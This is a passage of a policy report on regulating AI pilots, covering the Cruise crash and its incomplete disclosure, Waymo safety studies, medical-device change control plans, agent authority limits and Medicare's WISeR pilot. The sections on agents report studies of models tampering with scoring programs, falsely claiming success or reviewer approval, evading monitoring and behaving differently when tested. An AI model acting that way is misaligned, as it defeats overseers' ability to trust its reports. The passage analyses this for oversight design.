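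Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car's software had lost track of her, although a side camera still showed her legs. It also concluded that an attentive human would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Neither "stop" nor "pull over" is a safe instruction everywhere. The Cruise car moved when it should have stayed where it was, and many of the cars that stayed in place in Wuhan should have moved. A regulator therefore has to test how a car chooses between stopping and pulling over.

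The next day Cruise told journalists about the hit-and-run driver and its own car's braking, but not about the dragging. Its staff also met state, federal and city officials that day, planning to play the full video without explaining it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, a bad internet connection disrupted the video in some of the meetings, and the staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about it by then. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone.

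The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned in November.

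Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. In 2024 it paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Weeks before the crash, Cruise had published figures showing 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. The figures may well have been accurate, but an average collision rate can't show that a car will drive off with a person underneath it. The video footage did show this, and the DMV had to rely on Cruise to provide it.

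Regulators have since tightened some reporting rules and loosened others. NHTSA required Cruise to report regularly on its fleet, software and traffic violations for at least two years. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Previously they had no driver to ticket. In April 2025 the state's DMV proposed replacing disengagement counts with reports on system failures, hard braking and cars stuck in the road, which is the information a city would want after Wuhan. But in June 2025 NHTSA loosened its rules for all companies. They now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and no longer have to report damage below $1,000. This reduces paperwork, and the extra time may produce better first reports, but it doesn't address the problem with Cruise's report, which left out the most important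 fact.

### Federal exemptions and Britain's passenger pilots

The US federal government does not license robotaxi services. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles. A car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can usually meet them, and the company then deals only with the state. A vehicle without these features needs a federal exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year from one manufacturer.

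In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a new framework for automated vehicles and extended a faster exemption for research and demonstrations to vehicles built in the United States. Amazon's Zoox, which makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel, received the first of these exemptions in August 2025. In January 2025 NHTSA had proposed a voluntary programme in which companies would submit to independent assessments and provide more data. Companies with good results are the most likely to volunteer, so the regulator would learn least about those with poor results.

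Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding test than China's, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. China's requirement to match human drivers could mean matching the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. If those drivers cause a third of all crashes, a car that only matches the average has 50% more crashes than sober, attentive drivers.

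The British government plans to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, but in June 2025 it brought small pilots of taxi and bus services forward to spring 2026. A company needs a permit to run such a service, which can last up to five years. For a service like a taxi, the local licensing authority (Transport for London in the capital) must also agree. The company has to publish reports on how it serves disabled and older passengers and keeps passengers safe.

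The pilots are too new to have produced safety results. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reports that Baidu began road tests in London in late July 2026 with Uber and with Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft. FintecDaily reports that Baidu plans to carry the public in 2027. Transport for London would do well to ask what happened in Wuhan before it agrees.

### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

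The strongest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compares their crashes with police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. It also had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but these are so rare that this figure is much less certain.

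The choice of benchmark affects all of these percentages. Human drivers often don't report small crashes to the police, while federal rules made Waymo report almost every contact, so a simple count would make human drivers look safer than they are. Comparing injury crashes reduces this problem because people report them more often. A national average would also be unfair to Waymo because it includes motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

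The researchers' earlier study, of 7.1 million miles, shows how the benchmark affects the result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo had 80 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury but 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Both reductions are large, but a government that quotes the 80 percent figure for all crashes is exaggerating.

Waymo employees wrote the 56.7-million-mile study and chose its benchmark and outcomes, and the company has a lot of money at stake. But outsiders reviewed the method for the journal, and because the crash reports and Waymo's mileage are public, researchers elsewhere can repeat much of the calculation, which nobody can do for Apollo Go.

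Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, where human drivers would have been expected to cause 78 and 26. The advantage hardly shrank against the newest human-driven cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, so older cars in the comparison explain little of it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's property claims were 86 percent lower than those of the newest cars, and its injury claims 90 percent lower.

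*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, a method that needs no mileage data and covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. If driverless cars have far fewer crashes at junctions, those crashes should also make up a smaller share of their total. The paper's results fit the pattern in Waymo's study. But a company could have a favourable mix and still crash too often, so this method can support a comparison of crash rates but not replace one.

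The studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. The RAND calculation suggests that the studies can't yet show whether the same is true of deaths. Their results also don't apply to other companies, so Waymo's safety is not a good reason for a regulator to approve Apollo Go or Zoox.

### People who never agreed to the test

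Critics of road pilots object that companies are experimenting on people who never consented and gain little from the test, including cyclists, other drivers and pedestrians like the woman in San Francisco.

Supporters answer that pedestrians don't consent to human drivers either, even when the driver is a learner or a man of 85 with failing eyesight. They argue that if a robotaxi is less likely to hit a pedestrian than the driver it replaces, a government that banned it to protect her would be exposing her to more danger.

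I find no good way around this reply where the evidence exists, but the evidence comes late.

Waymo needed millions of driverless miles before anyone could show that its cars were safer than human drivers. Until then, the people who shared the road with them faced a risk of unknown size. Safety drivers, low speeds and small fleets reduce that risk, which is the best argument for expanding pilots in stages.

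An overall figure can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose robotaxis cut a city's road injuries from 100 a year to 60, while injuries to wheelchair users rise from two to five. Wheelchair users would have good reason to object. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists partly address this problem, and regulators could ask every company for the same breakdown.

Crash rates leave out other burdens too. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire chief objected to adding more robotaxis because those already on the road had got in her crews' way dozens of times that year. The state's utilities commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides across the city at any hour, and the city had no power to veto the decision.

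No government can ask every pedestrian for permission, but it can let local authorities refuse on behalf of the people who bear the risk. Britain gives local licensing authorities this power over taxi-like services. China requires the city government's approval, although a city government that hopes to attract the industry may not protect pedestrians very carefully. Either country could also require companies to publish their miles, crashes and stoppages as a condition of the permit. Waymo already publishes its miles and crashes, so the cost can't be prohibitive.

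## Do pilot results still hold when the AI changes?

A pilot tests one version of a system in one setting, and both can change before officials have read the results. Google released three versions of Gemini Flash, its fast and cheap language model, on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026 (Zeeb, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*). A hospital that began a six-month pilot with the first would have been two versions behind within two months. The hospital might be able to stay on the old version for a while, but suppliers eventually retire old models.

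Users also change what they use the AI for. Nurses who have software to summarise patients' notes may start asking it which patients can go home, a use the pilot never tested. Makers can cause the same problem by adding features one at a time. In the AI Airlock's second round, the MHRA found that several low-risk features of Numan's weight-loss chatbot, such as its long-term memory, together made it look like a medical device. Patients and roads also change, even if the software stays the same.

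### How a change control plan works

Under the usual rules for medical devices, a maker that significantly changes an approved product must get it reviewed again. If the review takes months, patients may spend those months with a fault the maker already knows how to fix. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this delay. According to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, such plans let makers make software changes they defined in advance without seeking approval each time. The idea comes from the FDA in the United States.

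The maker first lists the permitted changes and their limits. A reviewer can assess "retrain the model on more chest X-rays from adults", but "improve the model" is too vague. For each change, the maker then states which tests the new version must pass, on which data and with what score. It also describes what could go wrong and how patients would benefit. The body that approves the device reviews the plan together with the device.

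When the maker wants to make a listed change, it runs the tests in the plan. If the new version passes, the maker can release it, record the version number and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back. If the new version fails, or the change isn't on the list, the maker has to leave the product as it is or apply for an ordinary review. The reviewer is approving a method of testing, so a weak test in the plan will let weak versions through for years.

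### What the AI Airlock learned about the plans

The most detailed plan in the second round came from NHS England, for software that summarises a hospital stay. It covered changes to the language model, the instructions it receives, the reference data and the monitoring settings. Each kind of change had its own triggers and evidence requirements, and a person had to sign it off.

NHS England approved changes to the software using the same measures it used for day-to-day monitoring, including how often the software invented something and how much it left out. Under the plan, a new version that missed a threshold was blocked. This is a good design because the maker can compare the new version directly with the old one's record. But NHS England's completeness scores are erratic, and until it calibrates them, the same version could pass one day and fail the next.

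The hardest question was which changes need a new review. MHRA concluded that the answer doesn't depend only on the technical change. DeepX Health discussed letting its skin cancer software work with less confirmation from clinicians, which might not alter the model but would remove a check that the original approval relied on. Panakeia, by contrast, retrained its bowel-tumour software on better data. Version 1.1 outperformed version 1.0 and kept the same purpose and risk class, but existing guidance didn't make clear whether the update needed a new review. MHRA warned that makers in this position may resubmit everything, which delays improvements, or submit too little.

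The Airlock produced more evidence about writing these plans than about using them. NHS England worked with synthetic notes, and the other participants mostly discussed their plans in workshops. British law did not formally provide for the plans at the time. Draft regulations published in 2026 would do so, but only for products that an outside body must approve. That excludes TORTUS's note-taking software and Panakeia's tumour software, so the two companies would still decide for themselves whether an update is safe.

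### A scan reader retrained for a second hospital

Suppose a company's software looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. It did well in a pilot at a city hospital but misses more cancers at a county hospital with older scanners. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, provided a radiologist still reads every scan. The company must then test the new version on scans it did not use for training. The new version must find at least 88 percent of cancers at the new hospital and do no more than two percentage points worse than the piloted version at any existing one.

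The company retrains the software and gets these results.

| Cancers found | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| City hospital (400 cancers) | 368 (92%) | 352 (88%) |
| County hospital (200 cancers) | 160 (80%) | 182 (91%) |
| Both (600 cancers) | 528 (88%) | 534 (89%) |

Version 2 is better overall and much better at the county hospital, but it is four points worse at the city hospital, so the plan blocks its release there. If the plan had set a limit only for the overall figure, the company could have released a version that misses 16 more cancers at the city hospital.

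The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions read the same scans, so only the scans on which they disagree matter. Suppose version 2 missed 24 cancers that version 1 had found, and found 8 that version 1 had missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 100 tests. With only 50 city cancers in the test, a four-point drop would have been two cancers, too few to distinguish from chance.

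The company could retrain the AI again with more city scans. It could also run version 1 in the city and version 2 in the county, if the plan allows two versions at once. It would need a new review before using the AI to detect a second disease or using it without a radiologist.

Even if version 2 passed, part of the pilot would be out of date. Radiologists in the city may have learned that version 1 often misses tumours behind the heart, and so check there themselves. If version 2 finds those tumours but misses ones near the collarbone, the radiologists will be checking the wrong place. A test on stored scans can't reveal this mismatch, so the company should tell radiologists which kinds of error have changed as well as the new accuracy figure.

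### How far can two models differ?

Retraining an AI that reads medical scans changes a skill that testers know how to measure, but when a supplier replaces the language model inside an AI agent, the agent's behaviour can change in ways the pilot's evaluators never thought to test.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios where the agent could take a shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores its work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A hospital agent told to shorten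 a waiting list could similarly close referrals that nobody has dealt with.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so a customer who switched between the two would get a very different agent. The comparison exaggerates the effect of a routine update, though, because the models belong to different generations and Neon is not simply the next Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are a closer pair, and they cheated in 14.1 and 4.1 percent of runs. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

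NHS England staff asked whether a change control plan could cover a move from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6. In the Airlock, NHS England found that replacing a language model could be a major or a minor change, depending partly on whether the new model belongs to the same family. But models in the Gemini 4 family had cheating rates from 8.0 to 19.5 percent in Gray Swan's scenarios, so a shared family name is poor evidence that two models behave alike. These scenarios tempt agents to cheat, and a hospital's own rate might be far lower. The hospital would have to run both models on its own tasks to find out.

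Behaviour can also change when the model stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing another agent's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still did after an AI reviewer had rejected it. A pilot with one agent could therefore miss a problem that appears once a bank has 50 agents reading each other's work. Hong Kong's regulators, who plan to test whether one AI can supervise another, could check for this.

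### Which decisions may an agent take?

China's opinions of May 2026 address this problem by limiting what any agent may do. In Geopolitechs' translation, they distinguish decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may make alone. The user must be able to know about the decisions the agent makes alone and have the final say over them, and the agent may not exceed its authorisation.

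The opinions don't assign particular decisions to the three groups. A regulator might do it like this.

| | Agent acts alone | User authorises | User decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Pays a regular bill within a daily limit | Pays a new recipient | Raises the limit or takes out a loan |
| Prescription | Checks for interactions and drafts a renewal | Sends the renewal to a pharmacy | Starts a new medicine |
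| Traffic control | Lengthens a green light by a few seconds | Closes a lane | Closes a tunnel |

Payments fit the scheme best, because the money at stake is the user's own. The limit should apply to the day's total as well as to each payment, or an agent barred from making one payment of 5,000 yuan could make ten of 500.

With prescriptions, it is less clear who the user is, because the doctor operates the software but the patient takes the tablets. If only the doctor counts as the user, the patient has no right under this clause to know that an agent drafted the prescription. China has a stricter rule for online medicine. Its 2022 regulations forbid providers from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically, so they would not allow Doctronic's second phase in Utah, in which renewals go straight to the pharmacy.

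In traffic control, the users are officials, and drivers don't authorise the agent's decisions. When a decision lasts ten seconds, officials can realistically use their final say only in advance, by setting the shortest and longest green light the agent may choose. They may also need to approve some emergency actions beforehand, because an ambulance can't wait while someone finds the person who authorises lane closures.

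These limits are much more useful if they are built into the systems around the agent. A bank's payment system that blocks anything over the daily limit will do so whichever model is running. A limit written only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent overall, but increased it in four models. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had also taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

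### What the log has to contain

To check whether an agent stayed within its authority, an investigator needs to know what that authority was at the time. The log should record who authorised what, up to what amount and until when, along with the versions of the model and its instructions. It should also list every action the agent took or tried to take, including those another system blocked. Blocked attempts are especially useful after an update because they can show that something has changed even when no money has gone missing, as when a payment agent that used to hit its limit twice a month starts hitting it 40 times a day.

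For decisions that need approval, the log should also show what the person saw before approving and how long they took. Approval means little if, for example, a user taps "yes" to "Pay invoice?" without seeing the amount.

The agent shouldn't write this log itself. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about the same share. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. An auditor should compare the agent's account with records from the bank, the pharmacy or the traffic lights. The simplest test is to take each payment in the bank's ledger that needed approval, look for the user's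 approval, and investigate if there is none.

The Chinese opinions suggest blockchain for recording agents' behaviour in important uses. This can show that nobody altered an entry later, but not that the entry was accurate when it was made.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases that combined overreach and deception. No agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every case. With thousands of sessions a day, however, another AI will do most of this monitoring, and it will miss things too. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search records for cheating and treats the resulting rates as minimum estimates.

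### Do models behave differently in a test?

Language models can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, even if nobody programmed them to. Volkswagen did this by design when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, found that models secretly broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. In 2026 *Why do models task game* reported that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model, gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. Google also considers awareness of evaluation and deliberate underperformance in its safety testing, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has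 a section on them.

The evidence concerns language models and agents, which receive their instructions and information about their surroundings as text. A tool that turns a scan into a score receives much less of this information, so hospitals have little reason to worry about this problem with most imaging software.

A live pilot avoids part of the problem because the patients and payments are real, so there are no artificial details to reveal that it is a test. It would also include enough cases to reveal some misconduct. If an agent seriously misrepresents its work in 2 percent of sessions, a pilot with 150 sessions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example, but someone would still have to notice it.

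A pilot is usually the most closely supervised period of a product's life, and the agent may see text that shows this, such as instructions that mention a trial or a reviewer's comment on every case. If its behaviour depends on these signs, it could do well while doctors check every case and worse once they check 5 percent. The pilot's managers can reduce this risk by keeping the instructions identical in every phase and removing any mention of how much review there is. They should also have reviewers read a random sample from the less supervised phase as carefully as they read the first cases, and compare the error rates.

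### Re-test or monitor?

A government can require a new test after every material change, or let updates through and rely on monitoring with automatic limits.

Re-testing is especially valuable in medicine because it finds a fault before it reaches anyone. A hospital can re-test without repeating the whole pilot by running the new version silently alongside the old one and asking radiologists to look only at scans on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 3 percent of 2,000 scans, the radiologists have 60 to read. This won't reveal cancers that both versions miss, but it will show much of what the update changed.

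Re-testing can also miss a gradual decline. If each update may score two points lower than the one before, five updates can take a scan reader from 92 percent to 82 without failing a test. Each update should therefore be compared with the version in the pilot, as in the example above. Somebody also has to know that the model has changed, which is difficult when suppliers update it without telling the bank or hospital. Contracts can require notice, and a bank can also ask the model the same few hundred questions every night and investigate any sudden shift in the answers.

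Continuous monitoring catches unannounced updates and changes in how people use the software, as long as the errors show up quickly. For example, a hospital might take 100 chest X-rays a day, one of which shows a cancer. If an update raises the share of scans the software flags from 10 to 15 percent, the weekly count rises from about 70 to 105, and staff can see that within days. If the update instead lowers the share of cancers found from 92 to 88 percent, the hospital misses about 15 more cancers a year, and staff may not notice until some of those patients come back ill.

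The alarm levels are hard to set too. MHRA found that a change can be statistically detectable without mattering to patients, and the reverse is also possible. A national screening programme has so many cases that a trivial change could set off an alarm, while Eye2Gene, which covers rare eye diseases, has so few that a dangerous change might not set one off.

Automatic limits also need a safe state to fall back to. A payment agent can stop and leave the bill for its user, and traffic lights can return to fixed timings. Robotaxis have no such simple option, as the stoppage in Wuhan showed.

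A scan reader should be tested again before every material update, because its worst errors stay hidden and a late diagnosis can't be undone. Monitoring can be the main safeguard for a payment agent with a low daily limit, since customers notice missing money and banks can often refund it. The bank could start each new version on 1 percent of payments and switch back automatically to the old one after the first payment without a valid authorisation. Prescription agents are closer to the scan reader, because a patient may take the wrong tablets for weeks before anyone notices.

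## How do governments decide to expand, change or stop a pilot?

Officials can decide whether to expand, change or stop a pilot by applying a test written beforehand or by using their judgement after seeing the results. Most AI pilots rely on judgement. For example, Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time for any reason, and Shanghai promoted the pilots its experts liked best. The clearest written test is in American health insurance law, and since January 2026 it has applied to a pilot in which companies use AI to help decide which treatments the government will pay for.

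### The Medicare test

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In 2010 Congress created an Innovation Center within the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to test new ways of providing and paying for care. The law calls each pilot a "model".

Section 1115A of the Social Security Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation*, sets three conditions for expanding a model. The health secretary must expect the expansion either to save money without making care worse or to improve care without spending more. The chief actuary, who forecasts the programme's costs, must certify that net spending would not rise. The secretary must also determine that the expansion would not deny or limit anyone's coverage or benefits. The secretary may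 still choose not to expand a model that meets all three conditions.

*CMS Innovation Center* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the actuary's office certifies a model if it sees a 90 to 95 percent likelihood of savings. Suppose an evaluation estimates that a model saves $100 million a year, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of $80 million. The likelihood that the model saves anything is then about 89 percent, just too low for certification. With a standard error of $60 million, the likelihood would be about 95 percent and the model would pass.

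There is no such number for quality, which the secretary judges without an independent certificate, and the law bars courts from reviewing the decision. The secretary must "terminate or modify" a model that isn't expected to meet a similar standard, but the law sets no deadline and the secretary can keep a model by modifying it. The test is therefore much more effective at preventing a bad expansion than at ending a bad pilot.

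Of the 70 models that the center had tested by January 2025, it expanded four nationwide, and more than 40 had ended without expansion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the center cost the government a net $5.4 billion in its first decade. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, cites these figures as evidence that the center has failed. By these figures, the center has been a poor investment so far. But rejecting most models is also a useful result of testing, since some of the models that lost money might otherwise have spread across the country.

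### How WISeR works

The AI pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Six companies review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose the companies from 66 applicants, according to the digital rights group EFF.

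CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) lets a doctor either ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with another clinician. If the doctor goes ahead anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, the doctor or patient can appeal.

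CMS has a reasonable case for trying this pilot. It cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary operations can also injure patients. CMS also tried to exclude treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

The most controversial part is how the companies are paid. Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, but a WISeR company receives a share of the savings from its refusals. CMS calculates those savings by multiplying the number of refusals that stand by the average past payment for the treatment, then deducting the share that ordinary contractors would have refused anyway. If a patient's doctor later wins an appeal, the company must return its fee for that case. CMS also reduces the fees of companies with poor scores for accuracy, speed and service.

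EFF, which sued CMS for its records and opposes the use of AI in such decisions without strong safeguards, found that low scores reduce the companies' fees by only 5 to 10 percent. With a penalty that small, a company can still earn more by wrongly refusing care. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 requests for a $1,000 treatment and 700 of the refusals stand. If ordinary contractors used to refuse 3 percent of such requests, the savings on those 700 come to $679,000, and a company with a 10 percent share of the savings earns $67,900. If it wrongly refuses another 80 patients who never appeal, and CMS imposes the full 10 percent penalty, it earns $68,094, slightly more than before.

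The fee for a refusal depends on whether anyone contests it, so the safeguard is weakest for patients whose doctors have no time to appeal. CMS has stronger tools, since it can audit a company, withhold its pay or remove it from the pilot. But it must first notice the wrongful refusals. A clinician who reviews refusals all day may well come to accept whatever the software suggests, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment often did.

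### What happened in the first months

CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and launched it six months later. GAO reports that CMS's Innovation Center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build a model's systems and recruit participants. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished. According to EFF, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS had decided not to delay the launch.

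CMS soon warned four of the six companies, according to letters released in EFF's lawsuit (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned patterns of refusals in Washington state and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. The New Jersey company accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a short start-up period and said its technical problems had not affected the clinical reviews.

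Delays can burden patients even when their treatment is approved. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. On one trip in February, his clinic told him he needed approval first, so he had to make the trip again. In a survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The hospitals are not neutral, since they lose income when a company refuses a treatment, but the letters from CMS support their complaint about delays.

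The best evidence so far on the pilot's effects comes from a study in the medical journal JAMA, described in Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The researchers compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed.

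Levin-Scherz (2026) writes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that the effect on patients in the pilot could be larger, because the data also include people without Medicare. If half the injections went to people outside the pilot, and their care did not change, a 15 percent overall fall would mean a 30 percent fall among patients in the pilot. Levin-Scherz adds that treatments the pilot did not target showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

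Delays may explain part of the early fall in injections. If a quarter of patients waited six weeks longer than usual, that alone would reduce the first three months' injections by about 12 percent, and the effect would disappear in the next three months if waits stayed the same. Delays can't explain why use was still lower after that. Some doctors may have stopped offering the treatments because of the paperwork, which would save Medicare money even if no company refused a treatment.

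### Would WISeR pass?

WISeR has a fair chance of reducing spending, but CMS will have to count the total cost of care, including the companies' fees and any treatment patients receive instead. If Medicare avoids $100 million of injections but pays the companies $10 million and spends $95 million on surgery and physiotherapy for the same patients, it loses $5 million.

Quality is much harder to judge. Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, said the key question is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS plans to track deaths, unplanned hospital stays, emergency visits and signs that the original problem persists, such as new prescriptions for painkillers. These measures would reveal serious harm if it were common, but they could easily miss a patient who gives up on treatment, stops gardening and puts up with the pain.

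*CMS's CMMI Model Certifications* lists an encouraging precedent for CMS, an earlier model that required approval for repeated, scheduled ambulance trips. The actuary certified it, and an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. The precedent also suggests that requiring approval does not by itself break the condition about limiting benefits. But the evaluation's outcomes were suited to patients who might miss a dialysis session, and they may not reveal harm from untreated back pain, which rarely puts anyone in hospital.

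Independent doctors could help settle the question by reviewing a random sample of refusals, without knowing what the company decided, and following up those patients a few months later. CMS already plans to audit whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, but those audits can't show what happened to patients after a refusal.

The evaluation will measure the combined effect of AI and the new approval requirement, because the comparison states have neither. Even a clear success would therefore show little about AI itself. To separate the two effects, CMS would need some regions where people review the same requests without AI. It would also need new evidence before extending WISeR to more urgent care, because a delay that is tolerable for a steroid injection could be fatal for some cancer patients. EFF found a 2025 planning document that listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and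 MRI scans as possible additions.

### Written tests and the power to stop

Congress can also stop a pilot, whatever the evaluation finds. In May 2026, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that should have gone to Congress before taking effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December.

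Officials need discretion because no list of conditions can cover every failure. California's car regulator suspended Cruise only 22 days after the crash. It had no formula to apply, and a formula might not have covered Cruise's leaving the worst part of the crash out of its account.

When officials consider expanding a pilot, they have time to decide, and by then the companies, the agency and the minister who announced the pilot usually all want it to succeed. A sensible arrangement would therefore require a pilot to pass a written test before it expands, but let officials stop it at any time, with stopping rules setting the minimum grounds for doing so. Section 1115A comes fairly close, but it would be better with an independent judgement on quality and a deadline for the secretary's decision.

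A strict test can also deprive patients of a useful product, because a pilot that is too small may fail to reach 90 percent certainty even though the product works. The usual remedy is to treat the first results as inconclusive and extend the pilot or add sites.

### From the AI Airlock to new British rules

Some pilots are meant to change the rules rather than spread a product. Britain's AI Airlock passes its findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a panel of doctors, regulators and people from technology firms. The government launched the commission in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. At the time, the MHRA expected to publish the framework in 2026.

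MHRA drew several practical lessons for the commission from the first round. It concluded that makers need guidance on artificial test data and on monitoring products after sale. It suggested collecting reports of AI faults through existing systems, including the Yellow Card scheme, which people in Britain use to report side effects of medicines. It also saw a case for guidance on how software explains its recommendations, after clinicians in a project by the company OncoFlow called explanations "extremely important" for trust. But a convincing explanation can also make a doctor trust a wrong recommendation, so MHRA would need to test whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes.

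The commission has since reported, and the government has backed its recommendations. In response, it has promised to explore staged authorisation, the supervised early use of promising products. This would make a pilot a formal step towards approval, so the government would need to say in advance what evidence a product needs to move to the next stage.

Much less has become law. In late 2026 MHRA still said the Airlock's results "will help to inform" the framework, and it states that the Airlock's reports are not formal guidance. The draft regulations on change control plans are the closest thing so far to a new rule on a problem the Airlock studied. The Airlock itself has changed more quickly. Its third round has funding for several years and can include the longer tests its experts had wanted.

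This is a reasonable pace for legislation, but it leaves companies waiting. The MHRA could help by publishing a list of each finding with the commission's recommendation and the government's response, including the findings it decided not to act on.

### After the decision: chest scans in English hospitals

A decision to expand can take much longer to carry out than officials expect. In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. The software would highlight possible abnormalities, including signs of lung cancer, and move urgent cases up the queue.

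The trusts were supposed to sign contracts by the end of 2023. Angus Ramsay of University College London and colleagues evaluated the programme in the journal *eClinicalMedicine* in 2025 and found that contracting took four to ten months longer than planned. Of the 66 trusts, 23 were still not using the software on patients by June 2025, 18 months after the deadline.

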